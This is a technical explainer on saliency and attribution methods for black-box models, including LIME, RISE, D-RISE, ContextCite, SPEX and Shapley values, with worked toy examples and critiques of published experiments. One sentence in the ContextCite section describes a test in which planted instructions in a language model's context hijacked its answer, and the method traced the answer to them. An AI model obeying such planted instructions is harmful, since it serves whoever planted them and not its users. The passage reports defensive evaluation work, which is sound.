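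Another experiment tested whether explanations help people choose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about religion, because it relied on words that happened to go with one label in the training posts. For example, "Posting", from the message headers, appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the web pages. The researchers recruited 100 crowd workers for each combination of explanation method and way of choosing examples. Most workers picked the second classifier, although test accuracy alone would have favored the first. They did so somewhat more often with LIME's explanations than with those of the one-word-at-a-time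 method, but most chose it with either, so the result supports showing people explanations more than it supports LIME in particular.

The best-known LIME experiment concerns a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues built this flaw in on purpose, though people sometimes retell the experiment as if LIME had uncovered an accidental one. They hand-picked 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features of these photographs from an early layer of Inception. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

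Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier mislabeled a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators judged whether each answer mentioned snow or the background.

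| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The effect is large, but the design is weak. There was no control group, so some students may have changed their answers simply because they saw the same photographs and questions twice. The classifier's flaw was also very easy to see in a map, since snow fills whole superpixels away from the animal. Reliance on a photograph's colour balance would have been harder to catch. The study does show that LIME's maps can reveal a dependence on the background to people who have some training and a reason to look for it.

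### Probabilities or logits

LIME's paper and code both fit the surrogate to probabilities. A linear model can predict impossible probabilities, below 0 or above 1, as it did on the toy models. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) therefore fits its surrogate to the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value.

With two classes, the logit is the difference between their raw numbers. In the earlier saturation example, where hiding a patch lowers the first raw number from 8 to 5, the logit falls by 3 although the probability barely moves. So if each region adds a fixed amount to the raw numbers, a linear surrogate can fit the logit perfectly but will generally fit the probability badly.

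Fitting logits does little to help with interactions that are really in the model. For the AND model, it gives weights of 1.35 for A and 1.52 each for B and C, and R squared rises only from 0.71 to 0.74. For the OR model, R squared doesn't change, because the model's score takes only two values and converting them to logits only shifts and rescales them. The surrogate's prediction for the full image does become a valid probability when converted back, 0.96 instead of 1.1.

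People can read probabilities directly. In an example that comes with the LIME code, a classifier gives a newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Removing both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, which is close to the classifier's actual output. Logits also exaggerate unimportant changes. A rise in probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 changes the logit about as much as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91, so if most masked images have tiny probabilities, the fit may mostly describe differences among them. Logits are probably the better choice when the classifier is very confident and masking barely changes the probability, and probabilities are probably better when the user wants to know what would happen to the prediction.

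### From words to a language model's context

LIME also works on text, where the regions are words and hiding a word means deleting it. According to the LIME documentation, it deletes every occurrence of a word at once and uses 5,000 samples by default. Deletion needs no filler, but the shortened text may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

*ContextCite* applies the same recipe to language models that answer questions from documents in their context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues wanted to know which sentences in the documents had led the model to write a particular statement. For each sample, they delete each sentence with probability 1/2 and compute the probability that the model would still produce the original statement. They then convert these probabilities to logits and fit a linear surrogate with Lasso, weighting all samples equally.

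In one example, the context had 98 sentences and the method used only 32 masked versions. Ordinary least squares would fail because 32 equations can't determine 98 coefficients. Lasso can succeed because it favors solutions where most coefficients are zero, and usually only a few sentences matter. In this example two did, and removing both had an effect close to the sum of their separate effects.

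Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested *ContextCite* on up to 1,000 examples from each of three question-answering and summarisation datasets, with two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the highest-ranked sentences and measured how much less likely the original statement became. They also checked whether the coefficients predicted the effect of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 masked versions, the method matched or beat rankings based on the model's attention weights, on gradients, on similarity of meaning and on removing one sentence at a time. In a separate test, the context contained planted instructions that hijacked the model's answer, and the method ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

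A linear surrogate seems to be enough for many such tasks. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes linearity as a seemingly strong assumption, but reports that linear surrogates are often good at predicting the effects of removing training examples, input features, parts of the model or parts of the context.

A surrogate with one coefficient per feature isn't always enough. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that give each word a single number rate both "never" and "fails" as positive. But hiding "never" turns the classifier's prediction negative, so the two words make the sentence positive only in combination. *SPEX* therefore fits a surrogate that also has coefficients for groups of words.

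There are far too many groups of words to try them all, since 100 words form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Kang and colleagues rely on the observation that only a few groups matter for any one input. They code each word as +1 or −1 depending on whether it is visible, and write the score as a weighted sum of products of these numbers, with one product per group. This is a Fourier transform for functions of masks. They choose the masks using an error-correcting code, of the kind used to recover messages sent over a noisy line, so that they can tell from the pattern of scores which groups have large weights. The method handles inputs of about 1,000 words. On long inputs, it reproduced the outputs of masked runs up to 20% better than methods that give each word a single number, when tested on random masks that were not used for fitting.

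It needs around 20,000 runs for an input with 100 parts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold by using the fact that when a group matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. In the AND model, for example, B, C and the pair BC all have a coefficient of 0.15 in the +1 and −1 coding. Decision trees learn such nested patterns easily, so *ProxySPEX* fits an ensemble of trees to the masked outputs and then reads the group coefficients off the trees. In tests on three text datasets and one of captioned images, a linear Lasso surrogate stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while *ProxySPEX* continued to improve.

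*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that researchers have tested *SPEX* on only a handful of datasets. It also questions one of the tests, which compared the groups *SPEX* found with the supporting facts people had marked. Those facts were a flat list, which doesn't record what has to occur together. Even without this problem, agreement with human judgement would be evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

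A surrogate with groups fits the toy models perfectly, but its output is no longer a saliency map, because a map assigns one number to each region and the pair BC is not a single region. Butler and colleagues give formulas that convert group coefficients into single numbers for the parts. For the AND model, the standard formulas again give B and C 0.3 each, so the map doesn't show that they work only together.

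## How does RISE build a map from random masks?

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) runs the model on thousands of randomly masked copies of an image, then averages the masks, weighting each by the score the model gives the corresponding copy. It doesn't fit a surrogate model. Petsiuk and colleagues explain in their code repository that masks that leave important parts of the image visible get higher scores, so they count for more in the average.

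### From an expected score to a weighted sum

Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the average score over all masks that leave it visible. Let M be a random mask, M(λ) its value at pixel λ, and f(M) the score of the masked image. The map is then

S(λ) = E[ f(M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

This average is a sum over every possible mask m, weighted by its probability:

S(λ) = Σ f(m) · P(M = m | M(λ) = 1)

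The condition excludes every mask that hides the pixel. The remaining masks have a total probability of p, the keep probability, so dividing by p makes their probabilities add up to 1 again. Since m(λ) is 1 for a visible pixel and 0 for a hidden one, multiplying by m(λ) takes care of the exclusion:

S(λ) = (1/p) · Σ f(m) · m(λ) · P(M = m)

There are far too many masks to run them all, so RISE draws N of them at random and uses the sample average instead:

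S(λ) ≈ (1/(pN)) · Σ f(Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

Each run of the model contributes to the score of every pixel that its mask shows, so the amount of computation depends on the number of masks, not the number of pixels. Dividing by p only rescales the map, and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* omits this step.

### Drawing the masks

The derivation would allow hiding each pixel independently. Petsiuk and colleagues decided against this because small scattered changes to pixels can shift a network's score sharply, and because the number of possible masks would be enormous. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, they generate each mask in three steps:

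1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid of ones and zeros, where each cell is 1 with probability 1/2.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells.
3. Cut out a 224 × 224 window at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction.

The coarse grid hides whole patches and reduces the number of possible masks to 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion. Interpolation makes the final map smooth and avoids sharp edges in the masked image that the network might respond to. The random shift moves the borders between cells, so the map isn't tied to one grid.

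After interpolation, mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and a value of 0.3 dims a pixel to 30% of its original value. Covert and colleagues note that the map equals the mean score with the pixel visible only if one ignores the interpolation. In practice it is a weighted mean, in which a score counts half if the mask dims the pixel by half. The value given to hidden pixels also depends on when the code applies the mask. According to *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021), masking an image after preprocessing sets hidden pixels to zero on the preprocessed scale. If the preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training images, that zero is a shade of grey, not black.

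Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, numbers they chose by experiment. By default, Xplique uses 4,000 masks, a 7 × 7 grid and p = 0.5, while DIANNA uses 1,000 masks and an 8 × 8 grid and tunes p automatically. The phrase "default settings" is therefore as ambiguous for RISE as it is for LIME.

### RISE on the toy models

With p = 1/2, all 16 masks of the toy models are equally likely, so the exact map is easy to compute. For B in the AND model, the average score with B visible is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5.| Region | AND model | OR model |
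|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.7 |

RISE ranks the regions sensibly in both models, and unlike occlusion it detects B and C in the OR model. D has no effect in either model, but it gets 0.35 in one map and 0.7 in the other because every irrelevant region receives the model's average score over all masks. A value of 0.5 belongs to the most important regions in the AND model but would be below the irrelevant ones in the OR model, so only differences within a map are informative.

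The same problem occurs with real networks. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) presents RISE maps for a traffic sign classifier. The values ranged from 0.016 to 0.023 in one map and from 0.375 to 0.550 in another, so no fixed threshold could separate relevant pixels from irrelevant ones in both. The paper proposes a "debiased" version of RISE, which takes the average score when a pixel is visible and subtracts the average score when it is hidden. On the toy models, these differences are the LIME coefficients from the previous section, so D gets zero in both. A negative difference means that the average score was higher with the pixel hidden, as it was for pixels near the necktie in a photograph that a network labelled "suit". xaitk-saliency's *RISEStack* turns debiasing on by default.

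The ranking can depend on the keep probability p. In the AND model, B matters only when C is visible, so its visible-minus-hidden difference is 0.6p. The difference for A is always 0.2. If p is below 1/3, A therefore ranks above B and C, although hiding B in the full image lowers the score three times as much as hiding A. In the OR model, the difference for B is 0.8(1 − p), which grows as p falls. Lowering the keep probability therefore gives more weight to evidence that is enough by itself, relative to evidence that works only in combination.

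Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, saw a real map change in this way. Their method uses RISE masks to explain how close a network places two inputs in its internal space. For a photograph of a car and the caption "a bicycle", the map highlighted the wheels at keep probabilities of 0.1 or less and the body of the car at 0.2 to 0.9. When little else is visible, the network may represent the wheels as parts of a bicycle. Values between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best for most of their examples, but they recommend trying several.

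### Noise from the random masks

A real RISE map is also noisy because it uses only a sample of the masks. Suppose a model returns the same score c for every image. Its map should be flat, but by chance some pixels are visible in more of the masks than others, and RISE gives those pixels higher values. With binary masks, the standard deviation of a pixel's value is

c · √((1 − p) / (pN))

For c = 0.9, p = 1/2 and N = 4,000, this is about 0.014. With p = 0.1, it is three times as large.

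Interpolated masks reduce this noise by roughly a third because each mask value averages several cells. However, neighbouring pixels then share errors, so the noise forms smooth blobs about as wide as a grid cell, which are easy to mistake for real evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues show failure cases in which RISE picks out important features but leaves noise in the background, which they attribute partly to sampling.

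Subtracting the mean score from the finished map doesn't help, because it shifts every pixel by the same amount. The debiasing formula of Hatakeyama and colleagues has the same limitation. It uses the nominal p rather than the fraction of masks that showed the pixel, so it amounts to subtracting the mean score from the ordinary map and dividing the result by 1 − p. The division increases the noise and the differences between pixels by the same factor.

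Subtracting the mean score from each score before weighting the masks makes the constant model's map exactly zero everywhere. Dividing each pixel's weighted sum by its actual coverage (the sum of the mask values at that pixel) rather than by pN also makes the map flat, but at exactly c instead of zero.

Some noise remains in either case, because the other regions change the score from one mask to the next. For region D in the OR model, with 4,000 binary masks, subtracting the mean first lowers the standard deviation from 0.0135 to 0.0055.

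The formula for the noise doesn't include the size of the grid. The error of an average doesn't depend on the number of possible masks by itself, although Petsiuk and colleagues argue that a larger set of possible masks needs more samples. A finer grid needs more masks mainly because hiding a smaller cell usually changes the score less, so the signal shrinks while the noise stays the same. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) reports results that fit this explanation. Grids coarser than about 6 × 6 gave stable but imprecise maps, and grids finer than 12 × 12 gave noisy ones unless the number of masks exceeded 10,000.

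Coarse grids can waste runs too. On a 4 × 4 grid with p = 0.1, about 18% of the masks hide the entire image, so they give no information about where the evidence is. With the original 7 × 7 grid and p = 1/2, completely hidden or completely visible masks practically never occur. Sakowicz proposes a generator that rules out both and replaces the squares with irregular polygons. Together these changes improved the maps modestly in tests on ImageNet photographs.

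### How many masks are enough

The noise falls with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many masks. Meijer and Bos found that their maps' average standard deviation between random seeds was about 0.14 with 100 masks, 0.06 with 500 and 0.03 with 2,000. That is almost exactly the expected rate, even though their method selects the masks with the largest and smallest distances instead of weighting them all.

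Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, derive a guarantee for a related method, which weights each mask by how similar the network's internal representation of the masked image is to that of the full one. For scores between 0 and 1, and without dividing by p, a pixel's error stays below t with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

They state that 3,000 masks keep the error below 0.01 with 99% probability. But their formula requires about 26,500 masks for that, and 3,000 masks only keep the error below 0.03 with the same probability. Actual errors are usually smaller because the bound covers the worst case. However, the bound applies to each pixel separately, so a few pixels in a whole map may exceed it.

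*GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) is a toolkit for explaining the forecasts of Aurora, a large weather model. Its score is a forecast quantity, such as the temperature over some area, so the offset is a serious problem. For a temperature around 260 kelvin, ordinary RISE with 1,024 binary masks and p = 1/2 would have a noise of about 8 kelvin, but in one temperature forecast, replacing the selected input fields with smoothed versions changed the result by only about half a kelvin. *GeoXplain* therefore subtracts the means of both the scores and the mask values, then computes the slope of the score against the mask value at each grid point.

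To test convergence, Koprolin and colleagues made maps from two independent sets of masks on an 18 × 36 grid. The average correlation between the two maps rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks, where the maps were almost pure noise, to 0.68 with 1,024. They also report a "self-correlation" that rises to 1.00, but this seems to compare each map with the final one, which would make the last value 1 by construction.

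The two correlations are consistent with sampling noise. If the noise variance is proportional to 1/N, a correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks implies one of 0.06 at 32, which matches the measured value. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.9 would take about 4,300 masks. This extrapolation is based on a few forecasts by one model, so it is only a rough guide for other models. Comparing two maps made with different seeds is an easy way to check a particular case.

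### Spreading the masks more evenly

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) tried to get a stable map from fewer runs by drawing masks from a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers the space of possible masks more evenly than random draws do. Each mask cell has a brightness between 0 and 1.

They also replace RISE's weighted average with an estimate of each cell's total Sobol index, which is the share of the variance in the scores that involves the cell, either alone or in combination with others. For each mask and each cell, they copy the mask, change only that cell's value, and compare the two scores. The estimate is the average squared difference divided by twice the variance of the scores. With N masks and d cells, the method takes N(d + 2) runs, or 3,936 for their usual setting of 32 masks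 on an 11 × 11 grid.

In the toy models, with regions either fully visible or fully hidden, the indices are:

| Region | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 | 0 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

An irrelevant region gets exactly zero even from a small sample, because changing it never changes the score. RISE would still show noise there. But squaring the differences removes the sign, so a region that lowers the score looks the same as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues offer a signed version that takes the sign from occlusion. That version would again give zero everywhere in the OR model, where every occlusion drop is zero.

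They compared how quickly the two methods' maps stabilize, using 500 photographs, the EfficientNet network and a 7 × 7 grid. For each method, they measured the rank correlation between its map from fewer runs and its map from 10,000 runs.

| Runs | Sobol | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 7,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The figures for RISE are surprisingly low, given that Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 to 8,000 masks. This may be partly because a rank correlation counts the order of unimportant pixels as much as the order of important ones, and in a RISE map the order of unimportant pixels is mostly noise. The experiment doesn't show how much the Sobol sequence itself contributes, because the two methods also compute their maps differently. The paired comparisons probably account for much of the gain.

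Fel and colleagues also timed the methods with ResNet50 on the same graphics card. RISE took 13 seconds per image with 8,000 masks, the Sobol method 6.4 seconds and Grad-CAM 0.015 seconds.

### Captions and object detectors

RISE needs only one number per masked image, which can be something other than a class probability. For a captioning model, Petsiuk and colleagues use the probability of the next word, given the image and the words before it. For a photograph captioned "A horse and carriage on a city street", they made separate maps for "horse" and "carriage". RISE can also be applied to sentences the model didn't write, so they made a map for "white", which wasn't in the caption. They present these maps as illustrations and don't test them.

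RISE is harder to apply to object detectors because a detector proposes many boxes for each image, each with a position, a probability for every class and sometimes an "objectness" score, the probability that the box contains any object. Masking the image changes these proposals, so no single output corresponds to the original detection. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) solves this with D-RISE, which weights each mask by how well the detector can still find the original object.

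D-RISE compares the target detection with every proposal for the masked image. The similarity is a product of three numbers:

similarity = overlap of the boxes × cosine similarity of the class probabilities × objectness

The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. D-RISE weights each mask by the highest similarity among the proposals. If the best proposal has an overlap of 0.8, a cosine similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5, the mask gets a weight of 0.36. Because the three numbers are multiplied, a proposal scores low if either its location or its class is wrong. For detectors without an objectness score, D-RISE leaves out the objectness factor.

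The usual settings are 5,000 masks on a 16 × 16 grid with p = 0.5. On a Tesla V100 graphics card, one image took about 70 seconds with the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. The same runs can be reused for every detection in the image, because only the weights differ. A finer 30 × 30 grid gave more speckled maps, as expected from the argument about signal and noise.

The target can also be an object the detector missed, because D-RISE needs only a box and a class to compare with the proposals. In one photograph, a detector failed to report a backpack, yet the map for the backpack highlighted its straps. The detector had apparently responded to the straps, so the failure probably occurred later in its processing. A gradient-based method would have no detection to start from.

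The D-RISE paper tests the method against a known cause by training YOLOv3 on photographs in which every box around a fire hydrant had a blue dot at its top left corner. In one test image with the dot moved elsewhere, the detector reported a hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. The average map over many hydrant detections also had a clear spot at the top left corner. This is good evidence that D-RISE can find a small, localised cause, even one that a person would not expect. It is weaker evidence about causes spread over the whole image, which masks of this kind can hide only in part.

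## What quantity do the numbers in these maps estimate?

LIME and RISE both use a random sample of masks, so their numbers estimate the values they would get from running every mask. For simple masks, the two methods estimate almost the same quantity, the average change in the score when a region goes from hidden to visible while the other regions are hidden or visible at random. This average depends on how often the other regions are visible, which explains much of the disagreement between occlusion, LIME and RISE.

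### Where LIME's coefficients settle

Garreau and Mardaoui proved that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of masked copies grows, as long as the score is bounded, which a probability always is. Their theorem also gives a number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy, but this number grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and exponentially as the kernel gets narrower. With 100 superpixels and the default width of 0.25, these two factors alone come to more than 10⁴¹. Garreau and Mardaoui acknowledge that the guarantee is poor in such cases. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the usual 1,000 copies bring the coefficients close to their limits.

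In general, the limit is a complicated mixture of weighted averages. It becomes simple when the kernel is so wide that every masked copy has the same weight. The coefficient of region j is then

2 · ( E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f] )

E[f] is the mean score over all masks, and E[f | zⱼ = 1] is the mean over the masks that show region j. LIME shows each region half the time, so E[f] lies midway between the mean with the region visible and the mean with it hidden. The difference between those two means is therefore 2(E[f | zⱼ = 1] − E[f]). For B in the AND model, the mean is 0.5 with B visible and 0.35 overall, so the coefficient is 2 × (0.5 − 0.35) = 0.3, as before.

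The limit is also linear in the score for any kernel width, so if a score is the sum of two functions, its LIME map is the sum of their maps. The map for the average probability of two networks is therefore the average of their maps, provided both use the same regions and filler. This does not hold if the networks' raw outputs are averaged before applying softmax, because softmax is not linear.

### From LIME's coefficients to RISE's values

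Suppose RISE used LIME's regions and plain masks that show each region independently with probability p. Write E₁ for the mean score with a region visible, E₀ for the mean with it hidden, and β for the difference E₁ − E₀. Because the regions vary independently, β is also the region's coefficient in a linear surrogate fitted with equal weights. The overall mean is

E[f] = p·E₁ + (1 − p)·E₀

Subtracting this from E₁ gives E₁ − E[f] = (1 − p)(E₁ − E₀). Since E₁ is the RISE value,

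RISE value = E[f] + (1 − p)·β

For B in the AND model with p = 1/2, this is 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, which matches the RISE map. The mean score and the factor 1 − p are the same for every region, so the two methods rank the regions identically. The mean score is also the offset that gave the irrelevant region D a value of 0.35.

Covert and colleagues point out that RISE scores a region without using the masks that hide it. The formula implies that this doesn't affect the ranking in the limit of many masks, because E₀ follows from E₁ and the overall mean. With a limited number of masks, the linear fit is less noisy because it accounts for the score changes that other regions cause, which remain as noise in RISE. For region D in the AND model, the fit has a little over half the noise of RISE, even if RISE first subtracts the mean score.

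LIME matches RISE exactly only when all masks have equal weight. LIME's default kernel gives less weight to masks that hide more of the image, so default LIME can rank regions somewhat differently from RISE even when both use the same regions and filler.

The masks that Petsiuk and colleagues actually use break the identity in another way. Interpolation makes nearby pixels brighten and darken together, and the random shift spreads this link across cell borders. For any masks with mean p, RISE estimates

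E[f] + Cov( f, M(λ) ) / p

where the covariance measures how far the score and the mask value at pixel λ rise and fall together. A pixel can therefore get a high value just because it tends to be visible along with an important neighbour.

The size of this effect depends on how RISE draws its masks. Suppose the score depends on a single pixel and rises in proportion to that pixel's mask value. On a 224-pixel-wide image with a 7 × 7 grid, each cell is 32 pixels wide. The saliency value 16 pixels to the side of the decisive pixel is then 72% as far above the mean score as the value at the decisive pixel, and the value 32 pixels away is 25% as far above it, even though neither of these other pixels affects the score. More masks won't remove this blur, because it is part of the quantity that RISE estimates.

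### What the keep probability changes

Game theorists worked out the role of p before saliency maps existed. In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, Marichal and Mathonet (2010) consider functions of on/off variables, where each variable is on independently with some probability. They show that a variable's coefficient in the best linear approximation equals the average change in the function when that variable switches on and the others vary randomly.

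We can therefore compute a region's coefficient by writing the score as a polynomial in the z's, taking whatever multiplies the region's own z, and replacing every other z with p. For B, the results match the visible-minus-hidden differences found for RISE. In the AND model, 0.6zC multiplies zB, so B's coefficient is 0.6p. In the OR model, max(zB, zC) equals zB + zC − zB zC, so 0.8(1 − zC) multiplies zB and B's coefficient is 0.8(1 − p).

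| Keep probability | AND: coefficient of B | AND: R squared | OR: coefficient of B | OR: R squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

As p approaches 1, the other regions are almost always visible, and the coefficients approach the one-at-a-time drops from the occlusion map, which are 0.6 in the AND model and 0 in the OR model. As p approaches 0, they approach the effects of revealing one region in a fully hidden image, which are 0 in the AND model and 0.8 in the OR model. Occlusion is therefore at one end of a range of methods, with RISE and LIME with a flat kernel in the middle at p = 1/2.

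A high p is useful for measuring how much the score would drop if a small part of the image were missing, and a low p for finding regions that can produce the score when little else is visible. The two maps measure different things, so neither is more faithful than the other. Region A has a coefficient of 0.2 at every p because its effect doesn't depend on other regions, so a coefficient that changes with p is a sign that the region interacts with others.

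R squared also changes with p. For the same OR model, the linear surrogate explains 95% of the variance at p = 0.1 but only 18% at p = 0.9. High local fidelity therefore shows only that the surrogate fits the masks chosen for sampling, and the model may still be far from linear in general.

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, make p, the probability of keeping each patch or word, an explicit setting. They explain networks such as CLIP, which rate how well a caption fits an image, by masking image patches and words and fitting a surrogate to the ratings. They argue for a high p because heavy masking makes images unrecognisable and captions ambiguous, so the network's ratings of them are weak evidence of how it handles normal inputs.

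They tested the setting on 1,000 image-caption pairs by removing patches and words according to each explanation. Explanations made with p = 0.7 did better while less than half of the input was missing, and those made with p = 0.3 did better after that. This is consistent with each explanation being most accurate for inputs masked about as heavily as its samples.

### Shape detectors and linear models

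The same calculation applies to the shape detector of Garreau and Mardaoui, which needs k regions to be visible at once. Its score is the product of k variables, so each needed region has a coefficient of pᵏ⁻¹, where p is the probability of keeping a region. At p = 1/2, this gives their result of 1/2ᵏ⁻¹. With ten needed regions, the coefficient is about 0.002 at p = 1/2 but 0.39 at p = 0.9. If any one of k regions is enough instead, each has a coefficient of (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, which is small when p is high even though the regions matter, so no single p works well for both kinds of model.

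The coefficient doesn't depend on how much of the shape a superpixel contains. Hiding a superpixel that covers only a tiny corner of the shape still switches the detector off, so its coefficient is as large as that of a superpixel covering the rest. The coefficient does depend on the replacement colour. If that colour is bright enough to pass the detector's threshold, hiding the superpixel changes nothing and its coefficient is zero.

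Garreau and Mardaoui also solved the case of a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. The LIME coefficient of a region is then

Σ (weight of pixel) × (value of pixel − replacement value)

summed over the pixels in the region. It is the same for every kernel width and keep probability because a linear model has no interactions. Integrated Gradients gives the same total if its baseline is the filler image.

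One check of the formula used a handwritten digit with black as the filler. The model's largest weights were in the lower right corner, but the superpixel there contained only black pixels, so its coefficient was zero. Zero is the correct value for what that corner contributed to the score compared with a black one. It does not mean that the model ignores the corner, since white pixels there would have raised the score considerably.

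By default, LIME fills a removed region with its mean colour. If the model being explained is linear and weights all pixels within a region equally, that region then gets a coefficient of zero, however large the weights are. For example, suppose a region has three pixels with values 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each with a weight of 0.1. Replacing them with black gives the region a coefficient of 0.24, but replacing them with their mean, 0.8, gives zero because the region's average brightness stays the same.

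### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

For the shape detector that needs three regions, flat-kernel LIME gives each region 1/4, which leaves a quarter of the score unassigned. The Shapley value gives each region 1/3. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game.

A region's Shapley value is the average rise in the score when that region is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the regions one at a time, starting with all of them hidden. In the detector with three needed regions, the score rises from 0 to 1 only when the last of the three appears. Each is last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. The flat-kernel LIME coefficient, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value, averages over sets of visible regions instead of orders. A needed region changes the score only when the other two are both visible, which is true of a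 quarter of the sets, so its coefficient is 1/4.

The keep probability links the two averages. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) and *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) both use a theorem by Guillermo Owen:

Shapley value = ∫₀¹ β(p) dp

where β(p) is the coefficient at keep probability p. For three needed regions, β(p) = p², which averages to 1/3 over all p but equals 1/4 at p = 1/2. In the two toy models the coefficients follow a straight line in p, so their average equals their value at the midpoint. The Shapley values there are the same as the LIME coefficients already computed.

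Marichal and Mathonet interpret the Shapley and Banzhaf values as averages for someone who doesn't know what p should be. If all regions share one unknown p, and every p is equally likely, the average is the Shapley value. If each region has its own unknown probability, the average is the Banzhaf value.

The difference can change a ranking. Suppose a score rises by 0.15 when A is visible and by 0.5 when B, C and D are all visible. A flat-kernel LIME gives A 0.15 and each of the others 0.125, so A comes first. The Shapley value gives B, C and D 0.167 each, and occlusion gives them 0.5 each, so A comes last under both.

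Covert and colleagues compare these methods by the properties they satisfy. Occlusion drops, Banzhaf values and Shapley values all give zero to a region that never changes the score and equal numbers to regions that always have the same effect. Only Shapley values also add up, for every model, to the score of the full image minus the score of the fully hidden image. Covert and colleagues call this property efficiency, and it is one reason they consider the Shapley value the most complete of these summaries.

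When two regions merge into one, the merged region's Banzhaf value is the sum of the two old values, which is useful when the regions are somewhat arbitrary. If three regions are all needed, for example, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and merging two of them gives a region with a value of 1/2. The Shapley value of the merged region is also 1/2, but this is less than the sum of the two old Shapley values, which were 1/3 each. Under both methods, the third region's value rises to 1/2 although nothing about that region has changed, so a region's value still depends on how the rest of the image is divided.

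*WeightedSHAP* (2022) questions whether rules from economics are a good basis for explaining models. Efficiency, the rule that the shares must add up to the total, makes sense for dividing money because someone has to receive every dollar, but a saliency map doesn't need it. The Shapley value seems right for a user who wants shares of a total, but one who only wants to know what happens when a few regions disappear would do better with a high p, even though the numbers then don't add up to the total.

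KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, estimates Shapley values with LIME's procedure by changing the weights. For an image with d regions, a mask that shows s of them gets the weight

(d − 1) / ( C(d, s) · s · (d − s) )

where C(d, s) is the number of masks that show exactly s regions. With 100 regions, the masks that show just one have a combined weight of 1, as do those that hide just one. The masks that show 50 have a combined weight of only 0.04, although there are vastly more of them. LIME's kernel, by contrast, gives the lowest weights to masks that hide nearly everything.

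The formula divides by zero for the completely visible and completely hidden images. In practice, the surrogate must match the model's score exactly on both, so its coefficients add up to the difference between the two scores. In the AND model, the coefficients stay at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, but the intercept rises from −0.05 to 0.1, so the prediction for the full image is 0.9 instead of 0.75. The fit gets worse elsewhere. With only B visible, the surrogate predicts 0.4, while the model's score is 0.1 and the flat-kernel surrogate predicts 0.25.

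### Three choices behind every map

Of the three choices by which Covert and colleagues classify methods, the results so far concern only the last, how a method summarises the scores. Their inventory describes the methods like this:

| Method | How it removes features | Output it studies | How it summarises the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | zeros | prediction | drop when one region is hidden |
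| RISE | zeros | prediction | mean score when the region is visible |
| LIME for images | default values | prediction | coefficients of an additive model |
| KernelSHAP | values from other examples, averaged | prediction | Shapley value |

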